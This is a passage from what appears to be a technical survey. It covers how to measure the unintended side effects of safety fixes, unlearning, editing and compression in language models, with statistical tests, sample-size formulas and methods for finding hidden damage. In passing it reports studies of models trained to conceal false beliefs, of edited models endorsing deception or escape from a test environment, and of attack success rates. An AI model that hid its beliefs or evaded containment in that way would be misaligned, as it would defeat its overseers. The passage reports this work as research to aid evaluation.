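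The negative flip rate also misses some changes that matter. If a model used to recommend a useless dose of a medicine and now recommends a lethal one, both answers are wrong, so the change isn't a negative flip. Echterhoff and colleagues propose a wider measure that counts every wrong answer that differs from the old model's answer, because users may have learned to work around the old mistakes. But they doubt that consistency is worth much when the old model was very weak, such as one that solved only 3% of a set of maths problems.

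For open-ended text, an evaluator has to decide how much worse a reply must be to count as a flip. Echterhoff and colleagues counted any drop in a summary's score. By that measure, 49% of the summaries got worse between Llama 1 and Llama 2, even though the average score rose slightly. Many of those drops may have been trivial, so the researchers also report their average size.

The measured damage also depends on the judge. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on people's preferences and counted a negative flip whenever a judge rated its new reply below the old one. With the same training data and method, the negative flip rate was 55.9% with a reward model (a model trained to predict people's preferences) as the judge, 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1% with Llama 3. Some flips are obvious, though. When asked "What are the toughest questions in the world?", the original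 model listed examples, while the newly trained one avoided a direct answer.

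## What a claim of "negligible degradation" has to show

Developers often call the damage from a fix "negligible" because the score fell only slightly, or because a statistical test found no significant difference. Neither is enough, because an evaluation with few examples can easily miss a large loss.

Suppose a fix breaks 12 right answers on a 100-question test and corrects 6 wrong ones, so accuracy falls by 6 points. The drop isn't significant at the 5% level (one-sided p = 0.12), so the developer could truthfully report "no significant degradation". But the 90% confidence interval for the true change runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 13. If the same proportions of answers had changed on a 1,000-question test, the p-value would have been below 0.00001.

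### Harm, non-inferiority and equivalence

Let L be the true loss of accuracy, and let m be the equivalence margin, the largest difference that the evaluator has declared in advance to be unimportant. A developer might want to make any of three claims:

| Claim | In symbols | What the 90% interval for L must look like |
|---|---|---|
| The fix caused harm | L > 0 | Entirely above 0 |
| Any harm is below the margin (non-inferiority) | L < m | Entirely below m |
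| The change is small in both directions (equivalence) | −m < L < m | Entirely between −m and m |

A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error on each side. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets a stricter standard for non-inferiority, with a 2.5% chance of error and a 95% interval. It also warns that an interval containing zero isn't evidence that two methods are alike. In the 100-question example, the interval contains zero but also a 13-point loss, so it supports none of the three claims.

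Treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect is common outside AI too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant result. Equivalence testing comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

Non-inferiority is usually the right standard for a model's abilities, because a safety fix that makes the model better at maths is not a problem. The test should be for equivalence when a difference in either direction would be a failure, such as when an unlearned model should match a retrained one.

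TOFU's forget quality score and Chen and colleagues' side-effect check are easier to pass with fewer questions. Non-inferiority and equivalence tests encourage the use of more questions, because having fewer makes them harder to pass.

### Testing for harm

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test to check whether making a language model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate. In one experiment, they switched the attention calculations of Llama-3.1-8B from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. On the same 25,282 benchmark questions, accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, from about 42.4% to 41.6%.

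The test has four steps:

1. Score both versions on every question.
2. Set aside the 22,999 questions that both versions got right or both got wrong.
3. Count the other 2,283 by direction. Here 1,241 answers went from right to wrong and 1,042 went from wrong to right.
4. Calculate how likely a split at least this bad would be if changes in both directions were equally likely. This is the chance of getting at least 1,241 heads in 2,283 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.0000169.

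The test is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of an approximation, and one-sided because it tests only for losses. Questions with the same result in both versions don't affect the difference in accuracy, so they provide no evidence about which version is better.

Comparing the two versions question by question also makes the test more sensitive. If an evaluator treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.44 points, and the loss would be only 1.8 standard errors. But both versions answered the same questions and usually got the same result. The correct standard error is 0.19 points, which makes the loss 4.2 standard errors. With N questions and no true difference, the two variances are:

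paired variance = churn / N

unpaired variance = 2 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / N

With an accuracy of 50% and a churn of 10%, the paired variance is a fifth of the unpaired one.

The p-value measures the strength of the evidence for harm, not the size of the harm. Kübler and colleagues also detected a loss of only 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter model (p = 0.025), which many users would accept for a cheaper model.

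### Testing that harm is below a margin

The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) is the usual way to show equivalence. One test tries to rule out a loss of m or more, and the other tries to rule out a gain of m or more. If L̂ is the measured loss and SE is its standard error, the evaluator can claim equivalence at the 5% level only if both of these hold:

(m − L̂) / SE > 1.645

(m + L̂) / SE > 1.645

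Non-inferiority requires only the first condition. With a margin of 2 points, the model with 8-bit attention passes both tests easily, with values of about 6.4 and 14.8. With a margin of 1 point, the first value is only 1.1, so the model fails the first test.

The table applies these tests to four of the comparisons that Kübler and colleagues made with Llama-3.1-8B. The 90% intervals are calculated from their counts, and a negative loss is a gain.

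| Change to the model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss in points (90% interval) | Evidence of harm? | Loss below 1 point? | Loss below 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, same model run again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 (−0.14 to 0.10) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 (−0.35 to 0.26) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8-bit attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 (0.48 to 1.10) | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
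| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 (1.37 to 2.10) | Yes | No | Not shown |

The model with 8-bit attention got worse, but by less than 2 points. Whether that is negligible depends entirely on the margin.

The two 8-bit models also have almost the same churn (8.7% and 9.0%), although only one lost accuracy. A rule that rejected any model with more than 5% churn would have rejected both. But the model that didn't lose accuracy still turned 1,095 right answers into wrong ones. Running the same model again also changed 1.3% of the results, because of small rounding differences. An evaluator should therefore run the unrepaired model twice to measure the churn that occurs without a fix.

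A comparison can also be too imprecise to show either a difference or equivalence. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether the unlearning method SalUn benefits from changing only the weights that seem most relevant to the forgotten class. They compared it with changing all the weights and measured how easily the forgotten class could be recovered from the model's internal signals. They set a margin of 5 points in advance:

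| Dataset | Difference | TOST p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.4 points | below 0.001 | Equivalent |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.9 points | 0.20 | Undetermined |

The CIFAR-100 difference is well within the margin, but the results varied so much between classes that Habbati and colleagues estimate they would have needed about 40 classes instead of 10. They write that unlearning papers typically assert similarity "by inspection" and that nobody seems to have used TOST for such claims before.

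Equivalence is also only as useful as the model chosen for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the two versions of the method were equivalent to each other, but both left the forgotten class recoverable about 93% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the reference, a retrained model.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses TOST to compare unlearned models with the original instruction-tuned models on text they should still handle normally. The margin is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no measure passes. For English plot structure, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.79, which looks like real damage. For Dutch narrative voice, it fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, and the failure may reflect too little data. The paper says equivalence is "rejected" in these cases, but a failed TOST means only that the data didn't establish equivalence.

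### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how much harm the developer is willing to accept. If a chatbot answers a million factual questions a day, a 1-point drop in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong answers daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the questions are about and how serious the original fault was.

Researchers often base the margin on the smallest difference they can reliably measure. Lakens suggests this when there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points because that is about the smallest margin its 2,000 test items can support. Habbati and colleagues chose 5 points partly because results varied by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, although they argue that a smaller difference wouldn't matter to an attacker.

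*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which evaluates repairs to image generators, sets the margin for negligible degradation at half the benefit of a comparison method or twice the sampling error of the original model's score, whichever is larger. The researchers fix this rule before seeing the results, so they can't adjust it to get a pass. But when the sampling error determines the margin, a noisier test permits more degradation. For a safety fix, it would be better to choose an acceptable loss and then collect enough data to test it.

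### How many questions the test needs

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such a test:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)² × churn) / m²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, and the 0.842 from wanting an 80% chance of passing. With a churn of 0.14, which is typical for compressed models on MMLU, a margin of 2 points requires

n = (6.183 × 0.14) / 0.02² ≈ 2,164 questions.

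Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples this to 8,656.

The formula assumes that the true difference is zero. If the fix lowers accuracy by 1 point and the margin is 2 points, the test has to distinguish a loss of 1 from a loss of 2, so it needs as many questions as it would with a 1-point margin and no true loss. If the true loss equals the margin, no number of questions will give the fix a good chance of passing.

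Singh presents these figures as giving an 80% chance of passing TOST, but that is true only for non-inferiority. If there is no true difference, each of the two tests fails 20% of the time, and they never fail together, so the model passes both only 60% of the time. Lakens's planning formula allows for this by replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the requirement by about 39%. The table gives Singh's figures for non-inferiority and the corrected ones for equivalence, rounded to the nearest ten:

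| Benchmark | Typical churn after compression | Non-inferiority, 2 points | Equivalence, 2 points | Non-inferiority, 1 point | Equivalence, 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 2,993 | 4,150 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 4,735 | 6,560 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 8,656 | 11,990 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions, because compression changes fewer results on it. Even all 1,319 GSM8K test questions are too few to give an 80% chance of passing at a 1-point margin.

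These calculations require each answer to be either right or wrong. If a judge gives graded scores, the evaluator can replace churn in the formula with the variance of the differences between the two models' scores, though Singh doesn't test this extension. To detect harm, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which compares the measured difference with those that arise when the two models' scores are randomly swapped.

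### What published claims report

Singh's evidence concerns compressed models, not safety fixes. Compressing a model usually means storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, and developers often describe the result as nearly lossless.

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models from public records of individual answers. The models had 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of these. The most extreme case was a test of 198 geography questions, where compression broke 34 right answers and corrected 34 wrong ones.

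Most comparisons were inconclusive. Of 1,398 comparisons involving older models that volunteers had compressed, 4.9% showed equivalence within 2 points, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69.2% showed neither. Of 309 comparisons involving newer models from a single company, 77.7% showed neither. Better compression reduced churn and the change in accuracy by a factor of almost three, but many of the tests covered only one subject and had few questions.

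Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. The audit found 17 such claims in research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and excluded one because its recorded quotation didn't appear in the source. Of the remaining 16:

- None declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result.
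- None released the individual results for the tasks that the claim was about, although three did so for other tasks.
- Five reported too little for Singh to assess numerically.
- Of the other 11, ten had enough questions for a 2-point margin, given the churn Singh estimated from similar models. The remaining claim had 1,838 questions, and whether that was enough depended on the estimate.

Among the claims Singh could assess, most of the tests were large enough. The stricter formula for equivalence wouldn't change this, because the ten that were large enough had more questions than they needed. The main problem was that nobody had defined "equivalent" or published the data needed to check it. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false and warns that 16 sources can't show how common these problems are in the field.

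The audit shows how easily an evaluator can confuse a reported result with a claimed margin. An earlier version treated the largest change each source reported as the margin it claimed, and concluded that four claims were tested on too few questions. Singh later withdrew that reading, because a developer who reports a loss of 0.15 points hasn't claimed that the true loss is below 0.15.

Singh proposes a reporting standard with five requirements:

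1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net change.
4. State how many items the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the results for each item.

For a safety fix, the last requirement may conflict with the need to keep dangerous answers private. But McNemar's test uses only whether each model got each question right, so a developer could publish those results and withhold the text of the answers.

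Both models also need the same scoring rules. In one of Singh's experiments, changing how the software extracted the final answer raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% without changing the model's output. A safety fix that changes how a model formats its answers could produce a similar false gain or loss.

### Applying the tests to a safety fix

The statistical methods work for any two models tested on the same questions, but the typical churn figures may not apply to safety fixes. When Cho, Chunara and Behrouz fine-tuned a model on medical questions, churn on unrelated tasks was 7.2%. At that rate, a test with a 2-point non-inferiority margin would need about 1,100 questions. An evaluator should measure churn for the particular fix, ideally in a small trial before the main test.

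Claims about safety fixes can be as loosely worded as those about compression. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that unlearning leaves MMLU "essentially intact", because almost every method it tested stayed within 2 points of the original model. The exception lost 11.7 points on the largest model. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so if churn is 14%, a 90% interval extends about 0.5 points on either side of the measured loss. A measured loss of 1.4 points would therefore pass a 2-point non-inferiority test, but a loss of 1.9 would fail, although both are within 2 points.

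Even a proper test can miss a collapse in one subject. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU accuracy fell by only 1 point. At a churn of 14%, the 90% interval for the loss would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so RMU would pass at a 2-point margin, and it would still pass if churn were as high as 50%. But the model's accuracy in virology collapsed, and this accounts for just 0.3 points of the overall loss because MMLU has only 166 virology questions.

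**Damage near the fault.** An evaluator needs separate tests, with their own margins, for subjects close to the fault. These tests must be much larger than those in general benchmarks. With 166 questions and 14% churn, the smallest margin that gives an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test is about 7 points. A 2-point margin would require 2,164 questions on virology alone, and probably more, because churn is likely to be higher near the fault.

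Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and almost half the questions were either right every time or wrong every time. Removing these questions discarded only 11% to 14% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. The method works for compression because compression acts much like random noise, but a safety fix can erase something the model always got right. Evaluators testing a safety fix should therefore keep the stable questions, especially those closely related to the fault.

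**Rare but severe failures.** If a fix makes a chatbot recommend a lethal dose in one medical answer out of 1,000, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, which is well within any of the margins above. Such failures need their own test and a much stricter limit. If none occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to requests like the ones tested.

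Many safety tests are far too small to show that degradation is negligible. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which studies whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also avoid harmful actions with software tools, has about 252 results for each model and condition. That gave it an 80% chance of detecting differences of 10 to 13 percentage points. This was adequate for the effects it found, which were between 21 and 57 points, but it would be inadequate for showing that a fix has no side effects. For an over-refusal test with 250 harmless prompts and a churn of 10%, the smallest practical non-inferiority margin is about 5 points.

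**Many tests at once.** An evaluator who runs 20 independent tests for harm at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the fix is harmless. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks:

- The pooled test treats all the questions as one large benchmark, which works best when the damage is widespread.
- The max drop test asks whether the most significant loss on any benchmark is larger than chance would explain, which works best when the damage is concentrated.
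- Fisher's method combines the p-values from all the benchmarks and is a compromise between the other two.

For one compressed model, the pooled test found no significant degradation (p = 0.21), but the max drop test did (p = 0.014). On GPQA, compression turned 17 right answers wrong and only 4 wrong answers right. Damage from a safety fix is often concentrated, so the max drop test is likely to be especially useful.

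If the developer instead wants to claim that the fix did no important harm on any of the 20 tests, it has to show non-inferiority on every one. This needs no correction for false alarms, but a harmless fix can easily fail. If the fix has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, its chance of passing all 20 is only about 1%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 5,400 questions per test instead of 2,164, at a margin of 2 points and a churn of 14%.

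Testing one model after the fix supports a claim about that model only. A claim that the method is harmless requires repeated runs of the fix, because results can vary between training runs. Singh compared two compression methods using five random samples of calibration data (the text used to adjust the compressed model). In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on which sample was used.

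*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) accounts for both sources of variation in a study of preference training, which is also a common way to make models safer. It uses eight random seeds and a margin of 5 points, or 8 of the 160 questions in a task. One 90% interval covers variation between seeds and another covers variation between questions, and every task has to pass for the main claim to hold. On one task, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.28 points, so the seed interval extends about 1.5 points on either side of the average. To pass the seed-level test, the average loss on that task would have to be below about 3.5 points.

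Repeating a test doesn't add new questions. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a method for making AI agents follow rules, ran six variants on the same 15 tasks. Treating the 90 paired results as independent would have made the interval too narrow, so the analysis treats each task as one unit. Average performance hardly changed, but the data couldn't show non-inferiority at the declared margin of 0.10. In four of the six variants, the test failed only because the interval was too wide. The same problem arises when several benchmark questions are about one passage, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a non-inferiority test for such grouped data.

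## Searching for side effects that no test set lists

More test questions make an estimate of damage more precise, but only for the kind of damage the questions can reveal. Somebody has to think of that damage before writing the questions. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it updated GPT-4o, and ten times as many maths problems would not have exposed the increase in sycophancy. The usual locality score for an edited model counts how many unrelated answers stay the same, but only for the questions on its list.

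An evaluator can search for damage without specifying it in advance. One way is to train a model to find questions that the fixed model answers badly. Another is to give a language model the replies from before and after the fix and ask how they differ. The evaluator can also compare the probabilities that the original and fixed models assign to each possible next word.

### Training a model to find bad answers

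Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless knowledge that unlearning had destroyed by accident. They define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set doesn't contain the answer.

The last condition separates collateral damage from the forgetting that the developer wanted.

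The search has two stages. In the first, a language model picks keywords from the forget set and writes harmless questions about them. If a harmful text explains how to mix two chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. This stage doesn't use the unlearned model's answers, so it produces an ordinary fixed test of nearby knowledge.

The second stage adapts to the model under test. A question writer, itself a model, turns a starting question into a new one, the unlearned model answers it, and a judge assigns a reward. Invalid questions get 0, and valid questions that draw a gibberish reply get 10. Other valid questions get between 0 and 9, with more for worse replies. Reinforcement learning then trains the question writer to produce more questions like those that got high rewards. The question writer also gets a bonus for variety, because otherwise it could keep repeating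 one successful question. Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that scored 10, then filtered out invalid questions, overlaps with the forget set and near-duplicates.

The tests covered four unlearning methods. Three removed 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons from a Mistral model, and the fourth, RMU, removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the table gives the share of replies that scored 1.

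| Method | Lowest score, nearby questions | Lowest score, searched questions | MMLU before and after | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU (gradient ascent plus random replies) | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.7, 5.1 |
| GAKL (gradient ascent, held close to the original on other text) | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.7, 5.5 |
| NPOGD (treats harmful replies as bad examples) | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.7, 6.0 |
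| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.3, 7.0 |

The original models never got the lowest score on the nearby questions, and got it on at most 1% of those found by search. The damage barely showed in MMLU scores, but MT-Bench scores clearly fell for LLMU and GAKL.

The 98.7% figure represents 74 of 75 questions, all of which Ko and colleagues had selected because the unlearned model failed them. It shows that the failures held up when they scored the questions again, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails ordinary questions. The 75.2% figure is better evidence of widespread damage, because nobody chose those 161 questions by looking at the model's answers. But those questions concern subjects such as drug regulation and explosives, so the figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use either.

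When Ko and colleagues sorted the searched questions by subject, RMU's were about viruses, vaccines and related research, much like its nearby questions. Their description of the searched questions as covering broader, unrelated topics is therefore mostly untrue for RMU. The other three methods failed on subjects as distant as cooking, folklore and entertainment. After unlearning with GAKL, the model replied to "How can you tell if a mushroom is edible?" by repeating the word "here". After NPOGD, it began to explain how to catch a butterfly, then produced a string of numbers and letters.

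The searched questions are also of little use for ranking fixes, since all four methods scored between 1.0 and 1.2 on them. Ko and colleagues ran the search on earlier versions of the LLMU model too:

| Training step | Harmful replies | Average score, nearby questions | Average score, searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.4 | 1.1 |

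The search found terrible answers even at step 400, when the nearby questions showed almost no damage. A long enough search may find some bad answers in almost any model, so finding them doesn't show how common they are. The nearby questions are more informative here, and they showed that most of the damage to nearby knowledge came after step 600, when training eliminated the last 4% of harmful replies. A developer who could tolerate those replies, or block them with a filter, might avoid most of the damage by stopping training earlier.

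The result doesn't depend on one judge. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues updated all the model's weights more gently, with three random seeds, and used three judges. The share of lowest scores was 21% to 24% on nearby questions and 58% to 61% on searched ones, depending on the judge. But the average score on nearby questions varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

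Training the model on the questions it failed restored its answers to the nearby questions, but it also brought back harmful replies, to 10% of the forget-set prompts with ordinary training and 90% with training that pulled the model towards the original. Ko and colleagues then added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Harmful replies stayed at zero, but after each of three rounds a new search found more questions, 87% to 95% of which got the lowest score. Once a developer trains on the questions that a search has found, the evaluator has to search again, because those questions have become another fixed list.

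### Harmless requests that share a pattern with harmful ones

A fix can also damage performance on harmless tasks that resemble the forgotten text in form rather than subject. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in models that answer questions about images. Its harmless tasks reuse patterns from the harmful replies in the forget set, such as a step-by-step layout or the phrase "fill A with B". The tasks are the same for every model, whereas the search by Ko and colleagues adapts to each one. But because they come from an analysis of the fix, they are more likely to reveal damage than the tasks in a general benchmark.

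Unlearning with RMU cut the success rate of attacks on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 65% to 0%. The model's scores on two general benchmarks stayed about the same or improved, but its score on a third fell from 39.6 to 31.7. The quality of its replies on harmless tasks fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests, instead of using RMU, left reply quality at 3.96 and made it refuse 32.5% of the harmless tasks.

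You and colleagues say that every existing method they tested causes severe knowledge holes, but their results include an exception. On a small Qwen model, KL-Min left reply quality almost unchanged, at 7.13 compared with 7.19. It also failed to remove the fault, since the success rate of attacks rose from 17% to 25%. Their own method, SPAR, worked very well on LLaVA, where it kept attack success at 0% and reply quality at 7.07. On Qwen it failed more badly than KL-Min. Attack success rose to 80%, but SPAR preserved reply quality, so a test for side effects alone would have rated the model as nearly perfect.

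### Asking a language model what has changed

A search for bad answers can miss a fluent reply that has changed in some other way, such as one that is more flattering or more political. Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find out how their behaviour differs, without a list of expected differences. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do this in five steps:

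1. They group prompts by topic and collect replies to the same prompts from both models.
2. For each group, they show a language model about 20 replies from each version and ask it to describe the difference.
3. They give this description to a second language model, the judge, along with a reply to a new prompt from the same group. The judge doesn't know which version wrote the reply. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply matches the description of the original model.
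4. They repeat this for 80 to 400 replies and test whether the scores separate the two versions.
5. They summarise the descriptions that pass.

The new prompts matter because a language model can find an apparent pattern in any 20 pairs of replies. If the pattern is a coincidence, describing it shouldn't help the judge with replies to new prompts.

The AUC measures separation as the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the original model scores higher than one from the changed model, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

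Testing many descriptions will produce some false discoveries. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions to 5%. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

p(i) ≤ 0.05 × i / M

The procedure then accepts the first i descriptions. With 135 descriptions, if only one passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0004. If 41 pass, the largest of their p-values must only be below about 0.015.

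Pope and colleagues tested whether the method can find a known change by instructing one copy of a Gemini model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Buddhist or somebody who wants power. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, using prompts about the other 35 to look for the difference. In every run, at least one accepted description matched the assigned persona, but this is a lenient standard because each run had up to 35 chances. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the persona. The figure was lowest, at 10%, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to, and highest, at 88%, for wanting to influence the world. Subtler changes would probably be harder to find, because Pope and colleagues picked personas concrete enough to show in open-ended text.

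**Real changes.** They then examined three altered models using three prompt sets. Persona asks whether the model would make a given statement about its values or personality. BOLD gives the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions and beliefs. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
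|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten factual edits | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Pope and colleagues used ROME to make ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B, one of which changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana. The edits had almost no effect on the conventional score for the Persona statements, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The average shift was about 0.015. The usual editing tests gave a reliability of 98% and a locality of 80%, which hints at some damage but doesn't show what kind.

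The drift was visible in the full replies. When a BOLD prompt was about an entertainer, the original model usually wrote about films and television, while the edited model often turned the person into an exile, a political prisoner or an assassination victim, with links to Albania or the USSR. This description of the change had an AUC of 0.88 within its group of prompts but 0.56 on other groups, so the drift was strong in some groups and barely detectable in others.

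Pope and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that the edited model was more willing to justify harm and deception. Their descriptions of the model endorsing deception, or escape from a restricted test environment, had AUCs of about 0.58, and only 0.49 to 0.52 on other groups of prompts. A judge with an AUC of 0.58 ranks a pair of replies correctly only slightly more often than chance.

The Harry Potter results depended heavily on the prompts. An evaluator who used only Persona would have found no side effects. On BOLD, the unlearned model more often left sentences unfinished, asked the user to supply the missing word, or gave vague and incorrect facts. None of the accepted descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, so the damage had spread beyond the subject of the unlearning, but it was mild, with a maximum AUC of 0.64.

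The choice of judge also affects this finding. Pope and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judges, and their averages imply these totals across the three collections:

| Change to the model | Qwen (main judge) | Gemini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten factual edits | 88 | 42 | 50 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 10 | 1 | 2 |

All three judges found many differences after the edits, but two of them found almost none after the unlearning. The ten findings could still be true, because a weaker judge may miss a subtle change, but given the disagreement, an evaluator should check them by reading the replies.

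Even an accepted description may be partly wrong. Many descriptions combine several claims about tone, subject and accuracy, and a description can pass if just one of its claims helps the judge. But the method is cheap enough to repeat, at about 10 cents per description for the edited model, or around $20 for all 200.

### Simple comparisons against feature-based ones

Some researchers compare features instead of asking a language model to describe the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable idea or pattern. To compare two versions of a model (model diffing), researchers run both versions' replies through a separate "reader" model and look for features that are active more often on one version's replies than on the other's.

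In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a simpler one, in which a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. They used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to find differences and another 500 to check them.

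They score each finding with two numbers. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears more strongly in one model than in the other. Accuracy is how often, in those cases, it is the model that the finding named. A single combined score would hide an important distinction. If an evaluator subtracts the share of prompts that contradict a finding from the share that support it, the result is

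frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This score is 3.4% for a behaviour that appears on 3.4% of prompts and always in the predicted model. It is also 3.4% for a behaviour that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 51.7% of the time. The first could be a rare and serious fault, while the second is hardly a difference.

In the first case, a real one, Kempf and colleagues studied a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, training that makes a model misbehave more broadly. Both methods showed that the model gave harmful advice, a finding with 100% accuracy and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the simpler method showed that the model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

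Across three pairs of models, the two methods were about equally good on accuracy, frequency and how interesting their findings were. The simpler method described behaviour more generally. For example, when a new version of Gemini used more tables, the simpler method identified that the model organised information in tables, whereas the feature-based method identified more vertical bars and hyphens. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change by counting the replies with tables, whose share had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. An evaluator looking for side effects can therefore start with the simpler method and use features for details of wording or format.

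When a Gemma model was trained to assume that its user was a woman, neither method detected the assumption. They did find shorter replies and occasional breakdowns, which were real side effects of the training. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and even those did so rarely and inconsistently. Kempf and colleagues point out that their scores apply only to differences that a method has found, so they don't measure how many it missed. They don't consider these methods ready to serve as a safety audit on their own.

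### Comparing probabilities instead of replies

A change may be visible in a model's probabilities before it appears in its replies. If a fix raises the probability of a strange word from one in a million to one in a thousand, a few hundred replies may not contain it. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for such changes on ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

At each position in a text, the original and fine-tuned models both give every possible next token a logit, a raw score that is converted into a probability. Diff Mining subtracts the original model's logit from the fine-tuned model's and lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token appears across all the lists, of which there are 30,000 at the recommended settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions per text. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may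 favour the word "cake" even in an unrelated article.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The most frequently boosted tokens included ones related to at least a third of these beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matches the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The choice of text affected the results here too. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which correspond to a belief about replies in Spanish, and maths problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

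The tokens show only the subject of a change. Kocher and colleagues matched "chocolate" to a belief on a list they already had, but an evaluator without that list would have to guess what the model does with chocolate. To test whether the tokens help somebody who doesn't know the answer, the researchers gave the tokens to an AI agent that could also question both models. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning better with these tokens than with tokens from an earlier method based on internal activations, even when the developer had mixed twice as much unrelated text into the training data.

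For a safety fix, many of the boosted tokens, such as words that models use in refusals, would probably reflect the intended change. The method also counts only increases. Lost knowledge is more likely to appear as a decrease, so an evaluator looking for unintended damage should also subtract in the opposite direction.

### Testing for a shift in one kind of behaviour

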